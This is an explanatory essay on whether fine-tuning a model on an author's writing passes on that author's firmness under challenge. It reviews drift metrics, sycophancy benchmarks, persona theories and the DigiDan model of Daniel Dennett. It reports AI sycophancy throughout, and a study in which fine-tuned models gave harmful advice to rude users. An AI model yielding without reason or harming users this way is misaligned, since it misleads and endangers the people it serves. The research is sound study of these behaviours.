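# Does Fine-Tuning a Model on One Person's Writing Give It That Person's Resistance to Pressure?

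## How firmness differs from style and stated positions

A language model learns to predict which words come next by training on very large amounts of text. Further training on one person's writing often leads it to produce new text that reads as if that person had written it. It is less clear what else this training passes on, including whether the model acquires the person's resistance to pressure and gives up a view about as readily as the person would.

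Suppose a philosopher has written several books arguing that people have free will even if every event has a prior cause, and someone trains a model on them. When a user asks about free will, the model gives the philosopher's answer in something close to the philosopher's voice. The user says the answer is wrong, and the model restates its case. The user says again that it is wrong, and adds that serious people dropped the view years ago. The third time, the user only repeats that it is wrong and sounds disappointed. The user has not offered an argument. The model might hold its ground, or it might write a well-written paragraph conceding that the view was probably a mistake.

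That graceful paragraph could imitate the philosopher very well in one respect and poorly in another, because the model might have acquired any of three things. The first is style, which includes vocabulary, sentence rhythm and a fondness for a certain kind of example. The second is the positions the philosopher stated in the training text, such as the view that free will and causation are compatible. The third is firmness, which is how little a person or a model moves from a position when challenged without good new reasons. Pressure is anything in a conversation that pushes towards giving up a position, whether repeated disagreement, an appeal to authority or emotion, or a weak argument.

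A model can match any of a person's firmness, style and stated positions without matching the others. It could hold the philosopher's views as stubbornly as the philosopher did and still write in the style of a press release. It could also be far more stubborn than the person it was trained on. Some people who write with great confidence are easily persuaded in conversation, and a faithful model of such a person would be too. Transferring firmness therefore means matching how one person responds to pressure, which a model that never yields to anybody has not done.

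### How such a model is made

Training first produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given the first half of a letter, it writes a plausible second half. Developers then usually add assistant training, which turns the base model into a helpful conversational partner. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, and can start from a base model or a finished assistant. Fine-tuning on one person's writing produces an author model. Pooled fine-tuning trains one model on the combined words or answers of many people.

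A cheaper method than fine-tuning is to put facts about a person into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers, without changing the model's weights. The prompt might include the person's age, occupation and earlier survey answers, or a transcript of an interview. The result is a prompted twin. "Digital twin" is the broader name for any model set up to answer as a particular real person, by prompt or by fine-tuning.

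Assistant training also affects how a model responds to disagreement. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) note in *FIGS* that training for helpfulness often makes models overly agreeable. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that the model agrees with the user or tries to please them at the expense of accuracy or its own earlier position. So if the philosopher's model concedes on the third push, the concession may come from the earlier assistant training and have nothing to do with the philosopher. The conversation matters too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a model's persona depends on the words in its context as well as on its fine-tuning examples. By the third push, that context contains a good deal of the user's disapproval.

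The question matters in practice because some proposals would use imitations of trusted researchers to do AI safety work. *Project MIRI as a service*, named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests fine-tuning the best available model on everything a safety researcher has written and consulting the replica. *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers* gives the main argument for such schemes, that an imitation should be about as well-intentioned as the people it imitates. But people trust a researcher partly because of how that researcher behaves under pressure, for instance when a manager wants a worrying result dropped, so a replica that shared the researcher's opinions but not their firmness would not deserve the same trust.

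### Measuring whether firmness has carried over

A commenter on *Project MIRI as a service* proposed asking the researcher and the replica the same questions and seeing how far their answers differ. Survey researchers do something similar with held-out questions, which the real person answered but whose answers the model never saw. Both checks are useful for comparing stated positions, but they can't measure firmness because they don't challenge the answers.

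A test of firmness needs two readings of the same stance. A stance is the position held on one topic, often recorded on a numbered scale, say from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). For person *i* on a given topic, drift is the stance after a challenge minus the stance before it, counted towards the challenger:

drift = direction × (stance after − stance before)

The direction is +1 if the challenger argues for the top of the scale and −1 if they argue for the bottom. Someone who starts at 6, hears a challenger argue for 1 and ends at 4 has a drift of −1 × (4 − 6), or 2 points. Zero drift means the person did not move, and negative drift means they moved further from the challenger's position. When the challenge contains no good new reason, low drift means high firmness.

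Each person's twin then faces the same challenge as the person. Firmness has carried over only if the twin's drift tracks the person's drift across people and topics, which is a much stricter condition than equal averages. For example, if four people drift by 0, 0, 2 and 2 points and each of their twins drifts by 1 point, both groups average 1 point, and a researcher who compared only the averages would report a perfect match. But the twins of the two people who held firm gave way, and the twins of the other two moved only half as far as they should have. Guessing 1 point for everyone, without knowing anything about them, would have produced the same figures.

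| | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real drift | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Twins that all drift alike | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twins with the order reversed | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twins that track, but yield too much | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The other rows show how the average can mislead in both directions. With the order reversed, the average and the spread are both right, but every twin is wrong. In the bottom row, the average is off by one point, but the twins differ from one another exactly as the people do. One would expect this pattern if fine-tuning had passed on each person's firmness and assistant training had then made every twin more agreeable by the same amount.

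The straight line "twin's drift = *a* + *b* × person's drift" summarises the difference. The slope *b* measures tracking, and *a* is a constant that applies to all the twins. When the twins all drift alike, *b* is 0. When their order is reversed, *b* is −1. In the bottom row, *a* and *b* are both 1. Knowing that the twins and the people have the same average drift isn't enough to determine either *a* or *b*.

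Differences between topics can make twins appear to track individual people's firmness when they do not. People may yield easily on the best route to the airport and hardly at all on abortion. If twins do the same, the pooled data will show a positive slope even if the twins are interchangeable, because they have learned only which topics people care about. The comparison therefore has to hold among different people on the same topic. It also requires real people's stances from before and after a challenge, which ordinary opinion surveys do not collect. The DEBATE benchmark, which compares simulated people with real ones whose opinions were challenged, is one of the few sources of such data.

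### Giving in, changing one's mind and answering again

A model can change its answer after a challenge and still be firm. Capitulation means giving up a position under pressure without a good reason. If the user had instead shown the philosopher's model a flaw in the central argument, the philosopher might have revised the answer too.

Pulipaka and colleagues turn this into two rules for scoring conversations. In their example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the model replies that a missed deadline does not establish intent. If the team lead answers "I need you to take my side", the model should keep its judgment, because the reasons have not changed. If the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to withholding the work, the model should change its judgment, and refusing to do so also counts as a failure. They score sympathy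 separately, since a model can acknowledge the team lead's frustration without conceding anything about the colleague. Several earlier benchmarks did not make these distinctions. SycEval, for example, labelled any change of answer after a rebuttal as sycophancy.

According to Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, whether a change of answer is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be correct. Good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and a bare assertion is sometimes true. Their experiments also show how easily unresponsiveness can be mistaken for firmness. They measured how often models changed their answers to factual questions when either the user or a trustworthy source, such as a textbook or an expert, suggested a different one. On half of the questions, the suggestion was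 correct and the model's first answer was wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, which makes Opus 5 appear much firmer. But Opus 5 adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, so it rarely changed its answer no matter who suggested a different one.

The same thing happened within a single model. When Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to defer to the user, the models also responded less to reliable sources, and the two effects were strongly correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). If an author model yields less after fine-tuning than before, it may have acquired the author's firmness, or it may have become less responsive to everything that users tell it. Only a test with both kinds of challenge can separate these explanations. *Sycophancy Suppression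 Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses both. In one condition, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" In another, a reference note supplies real evidence, and in a further one, the user presents the same evidence as their own claim.

The experiments with trustworthy sources and reference notes used questions with known answers. The question of free will has no known answer, and neither do most of the topics on which a person's firmness is interesting. Qian (2026) points out in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* that on opinion questions, keeping a position is not automatically better than changing it. For a twin, the real person's response to the same challenge can stand in for a known answer.

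A model may also change its answer just because someone asks the question again. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed between 4% and 11% of their answers when asked only "Are you sure?", which contains no information about the question. They changed between 15% and 34% when given explicit false claims. Counting every change after a false claim as yielding to it would overstate the claim's effect.

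*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful separation, and it studied debates among copies of a model. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, independently answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from the academic benchmark MMLU-Pro. The researchers kept the 1,040 usable questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 pairs of one copy and one question. For each pair, the copy reconsidered the same first answer three separate times, once alone, once after seeing the other four copies' answers, and once after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

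The copies changed 36.98% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.85% when they saw the others' answers, and 50.56% when they also saw the others' reasoning. More than half of the changes made after seeing only the others' answers came from pairs that also changed when the copy reconsidered alone, though not always to the same new answer. Without the solitary condition, all of these changes would have looked like social influence. Hao and colleagues therefore counted a change as conformity only if the copy had kept its answer when alone and then switched to an answer that one of the others had given. Of the 3,277 pairs that were stable alone, 960 (29.3%) met this definition.

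Of the 960 switches, 349 changed a wrong answer to a right one, 295 changed a right answer to a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. So even the changes that resulted from seeing other opinions were a mixture of corrections and new errors.

These percentages do not apply to other settings. The copies already disagreed on these questions, so their first answers were probably less stable than usual, and there was only one round of exchange. Results were very different for other models that reconsidered alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. On a harder set of science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told neutrally to answer again and 16.7% when told explicitly to reconsider. The same design can still be applied to the philosopher's model. The control would start from the same first answer and have the user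 ask about free will three more times without objecting. Only the drift beyond that baseline is a response to pressure. People need the same control, since they can also give a slightly different number when a survey repeats a question.

The opposite mistake is to read the tone of a reply as a change of position. Qian had small committees of models debate 50 opinion questions under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Under friendly instructions, the models reported strong agreement with one another's arguments in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, against 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Yet in more than nine cases out of ten, a model held the same option at the end as at the start. A combative tone is thus a poor guide to whether a model will change its position. An author model that has learned to argue like a pugnacious philosopher may sound unyielding for several turns, and only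 measuring its stance again will show whether it has kept the view.

Even a second reading can be too coarse to detect drift. In a separate probe, Qian compared the effect of a peer's argument with that of neutral filler text of the same length, and asked models how far they still agreed with what they had written earlier. After pushback, Qwen3.8-27B went from completely to mostly agreeing with its earlier text in 46 of 55 cases, while the probability it gave to its chosen option rose by 3 percentage points. A scale with few steps would show no drift here.

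### What the label "digital twin" promises

The name "digital twin" suggests that these questions already have an answer. Engineers coined the term for computer models that continuously receive measurements from the physical system they represent. By that standard, a car's dashboard is a digital twin because sensors keep updating it, but a precise, static 3D model of the car is not. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) argues that the label greatly overstates what personalised language models do. It considers three readings of what a twin of a person would have to be and concludes that current systems satisfy none of them.

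On the least demanding reading, the model only has to write messages that people who know the person cannot tell from the real ones. For this reading, Annoni and colleagues rely mainly on a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Readers could often tell the model's answers from his. A stronger reading requires the model to have the information that shaped the person's life and to act as one coherent character at work, at home and among friends. The most demanding reading also requires conscious experience like the person's.

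The gap between the first two readings matters most for firmness. A model could meet the output test with style and stated positions alone, at least when judged one message at a time. The stronger reading includes characteristic patterns of thinking and reacting that persist across settings, and firmness is such a pattern. So a twin could fool every reader without showing that it holds its ground as the person does. Annoni and colleagues' criticism is conceptual, and they did not challenge any model and measure what happened. Other philosophers also disagree with them about the label. Voinea and colleagues think that "twin" understates the resemblance, because the builders aim to simulate that very person and not a close relative.

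They imagine a model trained on the philosophical writings of Derek Parfit, who was also a devoted photographer. If the writings don't mention where Parfit most liked to take photographs, the model can only reply "I don't know" or guess from what the base model learned about people in general. A philosopher's books may also lack examples of how the philosopher responded to pressure. The books contain views, arguments, and perhaps replies to critics that took months to write, but they seldom record what the philosopher did when somebody said "you're wrong" for the third time in five minutes. Without such examples, the model's response has to come from elsewhere in its training.

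## What a person's writing can teach a model about holding firm

Fine-tuning works on one word at a time. After each stretch of the philosopher's text, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the word the philosopher actually wrote next becomes more probable. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the words of the corpus, the procedure lowers this quantity:

loss = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Each term of the training loss measures how well the model predicts one word in one context, and every context comes from the corpus. If nobody in the corpus tells the philosopher "you're wrong" for the third time, no term measures how well the model predicts the philosopher's answer. Two models can therefore have exactly the same loss even if one would concede at that point and the other would stand its ground.

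Training on pages about other things may still change the answer as a side effect, because the model uses the same weights for all its answers, and adjusting them for one context affects the others.

Formatting the text for training can make it even less like a live argument. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes 30 models, each tuned on the books of one living author. In each training example, GPT-4o was told to write an excerpt of a certain length and content in the named author's style and voice, and the target was the passage the author had written. Characters in those passages may quarrel, but no example includes a user disputing something the author has just said.

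### Which kinds of writing contain a challenge

Some corpora come closer to a live argument than others.

| Kind of text | What it can show about the author under challenge | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Monographs | Answers to objections that the author selected and phrased | An opponent who comes back a third time |
| Published replies to critics | Answers to real opponents | The first reaction, and the critics the author ignored |
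| Interviews | Unrehearsed answers to live questions | Persistence, since most interviewers move on |
| Chat logs | Repeated disagreement, including concessions | Often the topics on which the author's firmness matters |
| Private letters | Doubts and concessions that the author kept out of print | The other side of the correspondence |

Fine-tuning on monographs could even make a model unresponsive to argument rather than firm. Philosophers mostly raise objections in order to answer them, so a rebuttal follows nearly every objection in their books. A model that picked up this pattern would rebut good arguments as readily as bad ones.

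Editing and selection distort the record further. An author who concedes a point in a first draft and finds an answer a month later publishes only the answer. People also have little reason to write up the disputes they lost. Chat logs and letters are less distorted, but few model builders can get them.

A corpus may not need many challenges to teach a model how to respond to them, however. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one human character helps another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help insults the helper, who then gives subtly harmful advice. When tested in ordinary conversations about other subjects, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of those where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations.

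So a model can learn a reaction to one kind of provocation from under 2% of its training texts and show it in live conversation, even when those texts are stories about other people. An author model might likewise learn its author's reactions from a few recorded quarrels. But all 100 stories showed the same reaction, while a real person's reactions would vary from quarrel to quarrel, and none of the stories was about giving up a position. In a related experiment with a base model, transfer was also much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories into text resembling ordinary pretraining data.

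### Two accounts of behaviour under challenge

One view, which descends from the superficial alignment hypothesis of 2023, is that fine-tuning teaches the model surface patterns and does not change how it responds to pressure. According to the hypothesis as quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training", and later training teaches it which formats to use with users. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises evidence for the hypothesis: about a thousand examples can be enough to turn a base model into a usable assistant, and the training mainly changes the model's use of stylistic words.

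The superficial alignment hypothesis was about making assistants, so applying it to an author model is an extension. Critics also point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* traces part of the disagreement to loose definitions of words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". These loose definitions also make it hard to say whether holding one's ground is a capability, a format or neither.

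The rival persona account holds that the model infers what kind of person would write such text and takes on that person's other traits, including firmness. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the main statement of this account, starts from the observation that predicting human text requires modelling the people in it. Continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Obama, and continuing a forum argument requires a model of the participants' goals and dispositions. On this account, pretraining therefore produces many characters, or personas, and assistant training selects and refines one of them.

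For any training example with input *x* and output *y*, Marks and colleagues ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" *The persona selection model* formalizes this question with a probability distribution over possible characters. Training on the example raises the probability of characters who would answer *x* with *y* and lowers the probability of those who would not. Marks and colleagues write about assistants, but the same reasoning applies to the philosopher's books. If people who write like the philosopher tend to be stubborn, training on the books should make the model more stubborn, even if no page shows the philosopher being stubborn.

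Some experimental results are consistent with this. Marks and colleagues describe a model that, after training on archaic bird names, answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century and said the United States had 38 states. Another model, trained to write insecure code, began expressing a desire to harm people. Describing a behavior can also teach it. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. An author who writes "I have never been able to let an argument go" may therefore give the model evidence that they are firm, though people don't always describe themselves accurately.

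*Story Imprinting* found that a model can pick up even traits that a character never states. In one set of stories, a helper gave good advice about spreadsheets while the narration described posture and gestures that hinted at whether the helper liked the work. After fine-tuning on the "liking" stories, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66% of the time, compared with 43% for stories with neutral narration and 16% for the "disliking" stories.

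Yet *Story Imprinting* also complicates the persona account. Its stories were in the third person and gave no direct evidence about the assistant's own character. Some of the traits that transferred were arbitrary, such as talking about bees after being told not to do something, which no familiar type of person does. The paper suggests that the model instead carries a reaction from one situation to another when its internal states in the two are similar enough. If so, an author model could acquire a reaction to being challenged without first inferring what sort of person the author is.

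The surface and persona accounts make different predictions about drift, the movement towards the challenger's position. Suppose researchers remove every challenge from several authors' corpora, fine-tune a separate copy of the same starting model on each corpus, and then apply the same pressure to every model. The surface account predicts that the fine-tuned models will drift about as much as the starting model did, so the slope *b* between the models' drift and the authors' own will be near 0. The persona account predicts that the fine-tuned models will drift by different amounts. Those differences will track the differences between the real authors only if the models infer the authors' characters correctly.

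Adding a few recorded challenges should also have different effects. The surface account leads one to expect changes mainly in similar exchanges on similar subjects, and the persona account expects them to spread. On this point there is some evidence, from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They fine-tuned five models on sycophantic answers to questions about one subject, such as law, and measured how often the models gave sycophantic answers about finance, security and sports. The rates followed a simple relationship:

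Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a bell curve, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. For sycophancy, the fitted line was close to the line where both rates are equal, so a model that had learned to flatter people about law flattered them about sports nearly as often. Unsafe advice, the other behaviour Mukherjee and colleagues studied, carried over less readily.

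This means that a recorded concession could affect a model's answers well beyond its topic, which has both benefits and drawbacks for an author model. People yield on some subjects and hold firm on others. If the philosopher's letters show easy concessions about restaurants, a model that generalises them almost one for one will concede too much about free will. However, the training answers in this experiment were sycophantic throughout, whereas concessions would be a tiny part of most authors' corpora.

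How well a persona lasts seems to depend on how it was made. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models prompted to play a character slid back towards their baseline behaviour as the dialogue went on. *Open Character Training* (2025) told both prompted and fine-tuned models to break character. The prompted models often reverted to the generic helpful assistant, while the fine-tuned ones generally kept their traits better. This is some evidence against the strictest surface account, but that training targeted the traits directly, which fine-tuning on a collection of essays about free will does not do.

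### A worked example of inferring firmness

To illustrate what the persona account implies about sparse evidence, suppose, with invented numbers, that two characters fit the philosopher's prose equally well. The firm one holds a position under challenge with probability 0.9, and the yielding one with probability 0.3. Before fine-tuning, the model gives the firm character a probability of 0.2.

Prose that both characters would be equally likely to write cannot separate them. However many chapters the model reads, the firm character stays at 0.2. Now add one recorded episode in which the philosopher holds firm. Bayes' rule gives

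P(firm | held once) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

Each further episode multiplies the odds on the firm character by three, because 0.9 is three times 0.3. This treats the episodes as independent.

| Recorded episodes of holding firm | Probability of the firm character | Probability of holding at the next challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
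| 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Three short exchanges in which the person holds firm thus raise the probability of the firm character to 0.87, which even many monographs could not do. A concession shifts the odds more than an episode of holding firm does. The firm character concedes with probability 0.1 and the yielding one with probability 0.7, so a single concession divides the odds of the firm character by seven. One concession after the three exchanges lowers its probability to 0.49.

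The calculation changes if style and firmness are correlated in the general training data. Suppose firm characters are twice as likely as yielding ones to write in the philosopher's assured manner. The prose alone then raises the probability that the character is firm from 0.2 to 0.33, and one episode of holding firm raises it to 0.6. If the model treated ten chapters as ten independent pieces of evidence, the prose would raise the probability above 0.99, even though the tenth chapter adds almost no information about the writer's character beyond what the first provides.

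In that case the model has learned a stereotype. It gives the philosopher the firmness typical of people who write that way, which may be right on average but wrong for this philosopher. Across many authors, the slope *b* could be positive, but only to the extent that style predicts firmness among them.

Selective publication also weakens the evidence from recorded episodes. Suppose authors print every dispute in which they held firm but only one in ten of those in which they gave way. About 99% of the firm author's printed disputes would then show firmness, but so would about 81% of the yielding author's. After three printed episodes of firmness, a reader who accounted for this selection would raise the probability that the author is firm only from 0.2 to 0.31. A model that took the episodes at face value would raise it to 0.87, and it is unclear whether fine-tuning corrects for the selection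 at all.

In practice, fine-tuning need not follow Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning amounts to updating on evidence in this way. They mention small models that seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning, which is more than selecting among characters already present in the model. Developers also often train on the same corpus several times, and a second pass over the same quarrel changes the weights again without adding evidence.

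### Why a famous author is a different case

The example assumed that the model had no information about the author beyond the text, which is rarely true for a famous author. Pretraining data may include the author's debates, interview transcripts, hostile reviews and other people's anecdotes about arguing with the author. Once the model associates the fine-tuning text with the author, it can draw on what it has already learned about how that person behaves, including things the books never mention.

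In the example, recognising the author might raise the probability of the firm character from 0.2 to 0.8, even if nobody challenges the author anywhere in the corpus. The probability would stay at 0.2 for a private individual who wrote identical prose. The training examples in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* make recognition especially easy because every request contains the author's name.

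The model has no such knowledge of an unknown writer, and even the writer's style is harder to reproduce. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models struggled to imitate everyday authors from a few writing samples. That study used prompts, and fine-tuning on a large corpus might work better. Supplying facts about the person may not help much, since *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that conditioning models on information about a participant did not improve their predictions of that individual's behaviour.

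Fame also has a drawback, because the model may have absorbed the author's reputation, and a reputation for stubbornness can rest on two or three memorable arguments. Fame also makes a successful test hard to interpret. If a model tuned on a famous philosopher's books held firm as the philosopher would, the firmness might have come from the books or from encyclopaedia articles about the philosopher. Researchers could check by giving the untuned model only the philosopher's name and applying the same pressure. If it drifted as much as the tuned model, the books would have added little. Using obscure authors avoids this problem, provided that somebody can measure how those authors respond to a challenge.

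### Why the starting model matters

The starting probability of 0.2 came from the model's earlier training, and builders can choose which model to start from. If assistant training had lowered the probability of a firm character to 0.05, three episodes of holding firm would raise it only to 0.59, compared with 0.87 when starting from 0.2. So whether the same corpus produces a stubborn or a pliable model could depend on the model's earlier training.

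Research on simulating people gives a general reason to start with a base model. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes base models as mixtures of the many people who wrote their training data, and assistant training as an attempt to create a single voice. According to *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026), assistants are also worse at predicting real human conversation. On Reddit discussions, their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was typically 50% to 100% higher than that of their base models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* found a similar loss across model families and a wider gap in newer models. If an assistant has lost most of its ability to imitate stubborn people, fine-tuning has to restore it.

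It is less certain that assistants yield more than base models do. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. After a correct answer, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could be measured mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training abandoned them more often than its base model did. The finished assistants gave way more than half the time on the answers they had held least confidently.

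Yao and colleagues also explain why counting changed answers can hide this. A model's answer has a lead over the alternative, and a user's claim pushes against that lead. The answer switches only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Assistant training made the leads about two to twenty times as large. When a claim came in the same prompt as the question, the assistants therefore switched less often than their base models, even though the claim often pushed them just as hard. This protection largely failed in conversation. When the user named a different answer in a second message, several assistants abandoned their most confident answers nearly as readily as their least confident ones.

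Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, got nearly the opposite result. Their base models gave up correct answers under rebuttal 59% to 78% of the time, and the finished models 43% to 68%. The choice of models cannot fully explain the difference, because both studies tested the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Yang and colleagues also used escalating rebuttals with justifications and citations, whereas the objection in Yao and colleagues' study gave no reason. When Yao and colleagues had the user name a different answer, Llama's base model switched about half the time, much closer to Yang and colleagues' 59%.

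A base model may therefore resist a bare "you're wrong" but still give in when the user offers something to agree with. Yang and colleagues found that base models agreed with opinions the user had already stated about 72% of the time, while finished models did so 92% to 94% of the time. That increase may matter more than the results on factual questions for a model trained on a philosopher's writing, because its users will often say what they think about free will.

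Even a base model may already yield to pressure. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lines of open models through 741 saved stages of training. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question, then measured how much more likely the model was to abandon it after a user disagreed than after a neutral remark. In most lines, the models already yielded before assistant training. In OLMo-3 7B, this difference in probability rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when developers added data containing instructions late in pretraining. Later assistant training raised the figure in some lines and lowered it in others, typically by about 0.11.

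Huang and Cai also looked at which questions made each model yield. Two assistants built from the same base model could yield equally often overall but on quite different questions. They then used other models to predict which questions would make the assistant Tülu-3 8B yield, after accounting for answers that changed without pressure. Predicting from an earlier stage of Tülu-3's training removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a sibling built from the same base model removed only 19%.

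An author model could inherit such a pattern from the assistant its builder started with. Two builders who train on the same philosopher's books might get models that concede on different questions only because they started with different assistants. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the assistant's manner also matters. When helpful and dismissive characters in the stories had different quirks, the assistant adopted the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. Prompting the assistant to be dismissive reversed the preference. Likewise, a model trained on a combative philosopher's books might rarely show the philosopher's habits while speaking as a polite assistant, but show them once a user addresses it as the philosopher.

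## Models trained on one author's writing, and what readers and builders found

The best-documented author model, DigiDan, imitated Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who wrote mostly about the mind and argued that free will is compatible with causation. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested how close a language model could come to professional philosophy. Dennett supplied his writings and answered the test questions himself.

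On 11 March 2022, more than eight months before ChatGPT came out, the researchers made DigiDan by fine-tuning GPT-3, the most powerful model OpenAI then offered. GPT-3 was a base model, so assistant training can't explain anything that DigiDan did.

### Building and testing DigiDan

The researchers converted 15 books and 269 articles to plain text, removed headers, footnotes and scanning errors, and cut the result into 1,828 segments totaling about three million tokens, which are short strings of characters that average three quarters of a word. Each training example had a blank prompt and one segment as its target, and the researchers trained the model on the whole set four times. Published interviews supplied 254 of the segments, about one in seven. These were probably the closest material in the corpus to live argument, since books seldom record how their author reacts to a challenge.

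Dennett answered the ten test questions, on subjects such as consciousness, God and free will, in 40 to 122 words each. The researchers then gave DigiDan each question as if it came from an interviewer, followed by Dennett's name, and let the model continue. They collected four answers per question without selecting for quality, but dropped answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence. They cut each answer at the end of a sentence once it was about as long as Dennett's.

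If the model went on to write the interviewer's next question, the researchers counted the answer as finished and ignored the rest. This was sensible for comparing answers, but the procedure stopped before any follow-up question, which is where a challenge would come.

Three groups then tried to pick out Dennett's answers: 25 experts on his work, nominated by Dennett and Strasser; 302 readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog; and 98 ordinary paid participants with at least a bachelor's degree. For each question, participants saw Dennett's answer and DigiDan's four in random order, guessed which was Dennett's, and rated each from 1 to 5 for how much it resembled what he might say. Most of the ordinary participants had never heard of Dennett, so they judged whether the answers resembled those of a real human philosopher. They also saw only five of the questions.

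| Group | Correct guesses (chance: 20%) | Average rating, Dennett | Average rating, DigiDan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 experts | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| 302 blog readers | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| 98 ordinary participants | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

The researchers had predicted that the experts would be right at least 80% of the time. The experts did no better than the blog readers, and the ordinary participants' results were not significantly better than chance.

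The experts picked Dennett's answer 51% of the time, choosing between it and four answers from DigiDan. The other 49% of their guesses were spread over DigiDan's four answers, about 12% each, so they picked Dennett's answer roughly four times as often as an average answer from the model. Their ratings also show a clear gap. Still, in four tries DigiDan often produced one answer that a specialist could mistake for Dennett's, which is impressive for 2022.

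### Which of Dennett's positions came through

Experts did best on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers (80% correct) and Jerry Fodor (76%), partly because Dennett called them Dave and Jerry while the model almost always used their surnames. They also did well on the nature of the self (72%) and on whether animals can suffer (64%). Participants said afterwards that they had relied mainly on style and content on those two questions.

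One of DigiDan's answers about animals said it was very unlikely that chimpanzees can suffer and compared treating them humanely with treating a stone well. It also said that nobody can treat a dog badly, then discussed what happens if somebody does. Experts gave 1.20 out of 5 to this answer and to another that described consciousness as "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". Schwitzgebel and colleagues agree that neither is at all like what Dennett would say. Ordinary participants, however, rated the consciousness answer 3.59, well above their average for Dennett's own answers. Nine of the model's 40 answers were not chosen by any expert, and their average rating was 1.68.

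Fine-tuning therefore did not reliably pass on Dennett's stated positions, which limits what a challenge to DigiDan could have revealed. If a user had objected to the answer about chimpanzees and the model had backed down, it would have given up a view that Dennett did not hold. His firmness in defending his own views would not indicate whether the model should have backed down.

DigiDan's positions could also vary between attempts. *How far can we get in creating a digital replica* (Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel, 2022), an earlier report on the project, gives four answers from a Dennett model asked what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. Two answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. None expressed what the builders took to be Dennett's view, that the phrase "phenomenal consciousness" is misleading, though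 he could accept the possibility of a conscious machine.

Nobody had disagreed with the model. If it was as likely to answer yes as no, a user who asked the question, objected, and then asked again in a new conversation would have seen the answer reverse half the time. Within one conversation, the first answer would remain in the model's context and might make the second more likely to match it, but the draft doesn't report by how much.

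Temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable words, adds to the difficulty. In pilot tests, lower temperatures made the answers more alike but also seemed to make more of them evasive, with openings such as "There is no easy answer to this question". If the model gave a reply like that after an objection, a tester might record it as a concession when the temperature had influenced it more than the objection had.

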